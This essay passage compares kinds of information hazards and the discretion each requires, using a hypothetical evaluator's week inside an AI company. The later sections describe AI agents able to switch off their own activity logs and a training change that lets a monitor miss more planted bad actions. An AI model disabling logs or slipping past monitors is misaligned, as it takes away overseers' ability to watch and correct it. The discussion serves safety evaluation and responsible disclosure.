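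Karnofsky's view depends on what the extra awareness achieved. It would be much weaker if companies newly concerned about safety could reproduce the useful results of the past fifteen years within a few months, because an early start would have gained very little. It would be stronger if people who entered the field because of the warnings had spent years developing most of the methods that detect or prevent serious failures.

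## How the discretion each kind demands differs

A good computer security researcher who moves into biosecurity has to unlearn some habits. jefftk (2023) listed several in *Biosecurity Culture, Computer Security Culture*, after about a year in the field. Computer security researchers explain in detail how they found a flaw so that others can find similar ones, and they try to break into any new system they come across. Someone who did the same with pathogens would be teaching strangers to cause harm, and there might be no way to fix the vulnerability.

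| Kind | Likely misuser | How long the danger lasts | Who decides on release | Whom to consult | May one mention that a secret exists? | Cost of saying too little |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability recipe | A rival developer, acting legally | Until others find it or improve on it, often years | The researcher or employer | Someone outside with nothing to gain | Usually, but not its subject | Nobody checks the work, and others repeat it |
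| Biosecurity knowledge | A skilled group or a state | Indefinitely, and it may grow | Often the scientist or developer; preferably an expert body | A biosecurity specialist | To the specialist; in public, sometimes not | Defenders don't know what to look for |
| Confidential commercial information | A competitor | Days for a launch date, a lifetime for customers' data | The company, unless the law protects a report | The company's contact, or a lawyer | Usually, but not if that reveals a launch | People rely on safeguards that don't work |
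| Security detail | Criminals, states, AI agents | Until users install a fix | The finder and the maintainers | The maintainers | Yes, once they have the report | The flaw stays open |
| Attention hazard | Anyone with a motive who hadn't noticed | Weeks as news, years if it inspires a project | Whoever speaks | Newcomers to the subject; officials for a specific threat | A hint may do the harm by itself | Nobody prepares |

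Identity checks work better for pathogen data than for training methods, because an engineer working for a rival would pass them. They don't help with a public warning, because its audience doesn't have to apply for access.

In biology, it matters a great deal how long hazardous information stays out of circulation. Bakerlee and Alexanian (2024), in *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions*, imagine a weapon design that accounts for 5 per cent of catastrophic biological risk over the next 30 years, and that others would rediscover and discuss widely in ten. If someone publicises it today, the world is exposed to it for 30 years instead of 20, so the risk from that design grows by half. They put the increase at 2.5 percentage points, which is right only if the 5 per cent is itself the chance of a catastrophe. If it is a share of a total risk of, say, 10 per cent, the design accounts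 for 0.5 percentage points and early publication adds 0.25, which is still a lot of harm for one careless post.

The right person to consult depends on the hazard. A biosecurity specialist knows which details matter, and a software maintainer can repair a flaw. A public warning is better tested on a non-specialist, because a specialist already knows why haste is dangerous and won't notice if the explanation is missing.

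Evaluators often say openly that they are withholding something. When a forum reader asked about METR's evaluation of GPT-5, Lucas Sato replied that METR had redacted details of a checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. Nobody could reconstruct the material from that list. With a biological hazard, it may be necessary to hide the fact that anything is being withheld. Bakerlee and Alexanian suggest that when a discussion drifts toward such a hazard, it is sometimes better to change the subject without explaining, since everyone in the room could infer from an objection that they were getting close.

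Saying too little can leave the people who are supposed to provide protection unable to do so. One of the eleven specialists in 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers* said that when companies that check DNA orders ask the US government which sequences are dangerous, it tells them only some of the ones it is worried about, because it regards the rest as an information hazard. The specialist thought this made no sense, and it does look like a bad mistake, because the screeners are best placed to stop a dangerous order but can't do so if they don't recognise the sequence.

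### A different skill for each kind

With capability recipes, the main skill is guessing whether a competent team could turn a finding into a cheaper or stronger model. This takes technical experience and some honesty about one's own importance. Conjecture, despite its strict rules, lets staff discuss an idea normally if it helps alignment and has only a very small chance of advancing capabilities. A researcher who can't judge that chance will either leak recipes or stop talking to colleagues.

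People handling biosecurity information do better to follow expert procedure, even when they feel sure they know better, because specialists disagree about what is dangerous and a clever newcomer's confidence is a poor guide. Bakerlee and Alexanian tell course participants not to brainstorm new ways of causing harm, to use well-known historical examples, and to consult others before doing anything public. They also list topics that seem safe, but the boundaries can be subtle. For example, saying that some DNA companies don't screen their orders adequately seems safe, but listing those companies would be a hazard, and few people would make that distinction correctly by instinct in the middle of a conversation.

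Commercial secrets require someone to keep agreements and to know exactly what they restrict. The limits vary even for one evaluator. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risk, has published reports on some unreleased models independently of their developers. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, SecureBio is in the lowest of Anthropic's three access tiers, and evaluators in that tier need the company's approval to publish. METR is in the highest tier. Anthropic can require narrow redactions from METR but can't veto its findings, and METR may question a redaction in public as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. An evaluator who relied on good sense instead of reading the contract could easily break one agreement or stay needlessly silent under the other.

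For security details, discretion is mostly a matter of timing. A vulnerability report is useful to the maintainers immediately, dangerous if made public before the patch, and useful to everybody some weeks after it. Reporting too slowly can also do harm, which is much less of a danger with a training method.

Attention hazards call for tailoring what is disclosed to the audience. One specialist interviewed by 80,000 Hours might give national security officials a detailed factual account, give other biosecurity experts a more general one, and not mention deliberate misuse to the public. This works for a specific threat, but it would be a poor rule for AI risk in general, because the public has to live with the consequences and has already heard of the danger.

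### What to do with a suspected hazard

People often don't know what they have found, so they need a routine that works before anyone has classified it. The published guidance can be combined into a short one:

1. Stop producing more of the material. Don't run another test or search for the missing step out of curiosity.
2. Limit the written traces. Conjecture prefers people to discuss secret projects aloud, and warns that a shared online document can keep deleted text in its history.
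3. Decide which kinds of hazard it could be, since that determines whom to ask.
4. Send that person a message without the details. Bakerlee and Alexanian ask people who contact them to leave these out and arrange a secure conversation.
5. Before telling anyone else, ask whether the information is needed to prompt action, whether this person has the power to act, and whether they can be discreet. These questions come from another of the specialists in *Anonymous answers*.
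6. Agree who will decide what happens next, and by when.

The last step adds to the published advice. It matters because a worried person can feel that they have done their duty by telling someone senior, but if that person is busy, the flaw stays unfixed.

Conjecture tells an employee who has said too much to speak to the project leader and the infohazard coordinator before going back to the people who heard it. This is good advice because a flustered request to forget one remark shows the listeners which remark was important. Conjecture also promises leniency for honest mistakes, especially in the policy's first months. Without that promise, an employee who feared dismissal would have reason to hide a mistake while there was still time to limit the damage.

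Discretion is harder when a stranger is talking openly about something close to one's own secret project. Conjecture advises warning the stranger only if one is confident of giving nothing away, and otherwise asking the project leader and coordinator. Many people probably overrate their ability to give such a warning safely, so asking first seems the better default.

### One evaluator's week

Suppose an evaluator from a nonprofit spends a week inside an AI company, on roughly the terms METR has at Anthropic. Her organisation may publish its findings without the company's approval, but the company can redact trade secrets, and she has promised to keep confidential whatever else she learns there.

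Suppose an engineer tells a safety researcher over lunch that reordering the training data has cut the cost of training by a fifth. The researcher should tell nobody outside the company, and nobody at her own organisation who isn't on the project. She should leave the trick out of her notes unless it affects the model's safety. If another laboratory later publishes the same idea, she still shouldn't say she has seen it work, because that would help anyone deciding whether to spend money trying it. If another researcher describes something similar at a party, she can listen but shouldn't add anything.

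Suppose a programmer is testing a company's model, and it answers a biology question much better than anyone expected, but she can't tell whether the answer is correct. She doesn't try variations of the question, because each good answer would create more hazardous material, and she leaves the record in the test system. The same day, she tells her organisation's biosecurity lead and the company's biosecurity contact that there is a result they should look at, and they read the full answer. Managers at both organisations need to know only how serious the result is and what would reduce the risk. Once the company has improved its safeguards, the public can learn whether the model crossed a danger threshold, without seeing the question or the answer. The biosecurity specialists should choose the wording of the public statement. Bakerlee and Alexanian think that it is generally safe to discuss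 how well current models advise on classic biological weapons, but that a model's ability to invent new ones could be a hazard.

Wednesday's secret is a release date on a whiteboard. She may tell only project colleagues who are bound by the same agreement and need the date to plan their tests. The date stops being secret on launch day, and she can then report that the company launched the model nine days after testing began, which readers need to know if nine days was too short.

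On Thursday she discovers that the company's AI agents can switch off part of their own activity log. She should give the company's security team the full details within the hour, including how to reproduce the problem. She agrees a publication date with them and describes the flaw publicly after they have fixed it. But if the fault is in an open-source program that other companies use, its maintainers need the same report. She should press the company to send it within a few days or let her do so, because the company may consider the matter closed once its own systems are safe.

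A tester with early access to a model may see it finish in an afternoon an engineering task that would take a specialist a month. The task is harmless, and this is the result she will most want to talk about. Hinting online that she has "seen something" would be the worst way to share it, because it would tell competitors that an unreleased model is unusually strong without giving the public anything it could check. She can tell project colleagues at once. She can tell officials before the launch if her access agreement allows it and they have something to prepare for. Everyone else should learn of it from the published test report, which should also say how many attempts the model made, how often it failed and how much help it had.

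When a friend asks an AI safety researcher how her week went, her safest answer is the one she gives every week, that she can't discuss work in progress. If she usually talks about her job and goes quiet only when something important has happened, her friends will soon notice.

### When a company's secret bears on public safety

The training trick was easy to keep quiet about because it seemed to have nothing to do with safety. Suppose the evaluator then learns that the trick also shortens the model's written reasoning, which the company's monitoring software relies on. She plants 100 bad actions to test the monitor, and it misses 10 with the old version of the model and 30 with the new one. The company has told the public that its monitoring is reliable, and the launch is three weeks away.

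Evaluators meet such conflicts. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, quotes someone familiar with past reviews who said that what outsiders need to judge a model's risk can overlap with what companies consider crucial intellectual property. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for keeping some safety information private: it could help malicious actors, or it is commercially sensitive. Anthropic's solution is to let evaluators see the information and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions.

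Here that solution mostly works, because the evaluator can disclose part of the secret and withhold the rest. She tells the company's safety lead about the result immediately and in full, and asks for a second monitor or a later launch. Her report gives the rise from 10 misses to 30 and attributes it to "a recent change in training". It leaves out the trick and, until there is a fix, the types of action that got past the monitor. If the company redacts the figures as well, she says that a redaction has affected her conclusions.

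The evaluator also needs to have established the cause properly. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI, which prevents Apollo from publishing information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Under such terms, the evaluator could publish the cause based on the comparison between the two versions of the model, but not based on a remark at lunch. The rule is irritating for an evaluator, but it also protects readers from rumors.

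A company can also soften a warning by changing how it is written. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, which relays Reuters' reporting, says that OpenAI removed non-public information from the report on the Hugging Face attack and also changed its structure, tone and emphasis, although the researchers maintained that the main conclusions survived. The evaluator would be wise to settle the wording of her main finding before negotiating over details.

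If her contract were stricter, she might not be able to publish at all. Reuters saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. She would then have to take the finding to her own organisation's leaders and a lawyer, who can work out whether whistleblower law or an exception in the contract allows a report to a public authority. She shouldn't leak the result to a journalist in the first week, while the company still has time to fix the monitor. She also shouldn't give up when the company refuses if it launches the model with the fault and keeps claiming that the monitoring works.

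Other developers may have found the same trick, in which case their monitors may be failing too. A warning that named the trick would help them, but it would also spread a method that makes AI cheaper to train and harder to watch. The evaluator can avoid much of this difficulty by publishing the test instead. Any developer could then plant bad actions before and after each change in training, and would notice if its monitor had started to fail, whatever the cause. UK AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, reports that its Canadian counterpart recommends a similar division for evaluators in general. They would share the purpose and method of a test but keep secret any dangerous datasets and the prompts that defeat safeguards.

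### Choosing people for sensitive roles

The evaluator's week required at least five kinds of discretion, though an employer filling a sensitive role may look for someone "discreet" as if that were a single quality. A security researcher who would handle Thursday's flaw perfectly might spend Tuesday testing how much biology the model knew. Someone scrupulous about contracts might keep Monday's trick secret for years, but also keep quiet about a failing monitor because the company preferred it. A gifted communicator could present Friday's result well but be unable to resist describing it early.

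Conjecture says it should by default avoid employing people who have difficulty keeping secrets. It gives no data for this opinion, and it admits that it can't rely on candidates to identify themselves, since most people don't know how they would behave. It also lists six things that make a leak more likely, and only one, "personality and life circumstances", is about the person. The others concern the work, such as whether a secret project is long, frightening, or closed to the employee's trusted friends. If the list is right, an employer has more to gain from changing the assignment than from trying to judge character in an interview. Conjecture considers giving people some work they can talk about, and letting a confidant know the outline of a project but not the technical details.

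The safeguards that companies and evaluators have discussed also mostly concern the evaluator's circumstances. Anthropic thinks evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they examine. Reuters reported proposals for company staff to observe embedded evaluators at work, and for a ban on working inside two laboratories at the same time. All of these could be useful whatever the evaluator's personality, but observers and bans protect the company against careless talk. They may also make excessive silence more likely, since few people criticise an employer's client freely while its staff are watching. In an open letter mentioned by RBC-Ukraine, more than 200 researchers ask instead for protection against retaliation by the companies.

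Habitual secrecy is easy to mistake for reliability, because failing to warn someone usually leaves no trace, unlike a leak. One specialist in *Anonymous answers* thought that excessive care was now a bigger problem in biosecurity than carelessness. This person was usually unimpressed by the secrets colleagues shared, and said that a few people had used information hazards to gain a great deal of influence, despite making too many mistakes in areas where others could check their work. The accusation is anonymous and names nobody, so it can't establish how common the problem is. But it suggests that it would be useful to ask a referee for an example of the candidate telling someone an unwelcome fact that they needed to know.

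People who talk too much and people who hoard secrets may both want to be seen as important. Another specialist said that nobody should share information to look smarter, and Conjecture insists that access to a secret is not a sign of status. An employer could reasonably worry about a candidate who seems excited about getting access to secrets.

Interviewers could also give candidates a case like the evaluator's week and ask what they would do with each item. A good candidate would treat the five items differently, ask to see the contract, and admit that they couldn't judge the biology. The guidance from Conjecture, 80,000 Hours, and Bakerlee and Alexanian contains no evidence that good answers, or any particular trait, predict how someone behaves after a year of keeping secrets under pressure. Such an interview is better at finding gaps in knowledge, which training can fill, than at measuring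 character.

Supervision probably matters more than hiring. If supervisors investigate only leaks, their staff will learn that silence is always the safe choice. Conjecture's project leaders check every quarter that the lists of who knows each secret are up to date. They could also ask then who else ought to know, and whether anyone has withheld something that a colleague, a maintainer or an official could have used.
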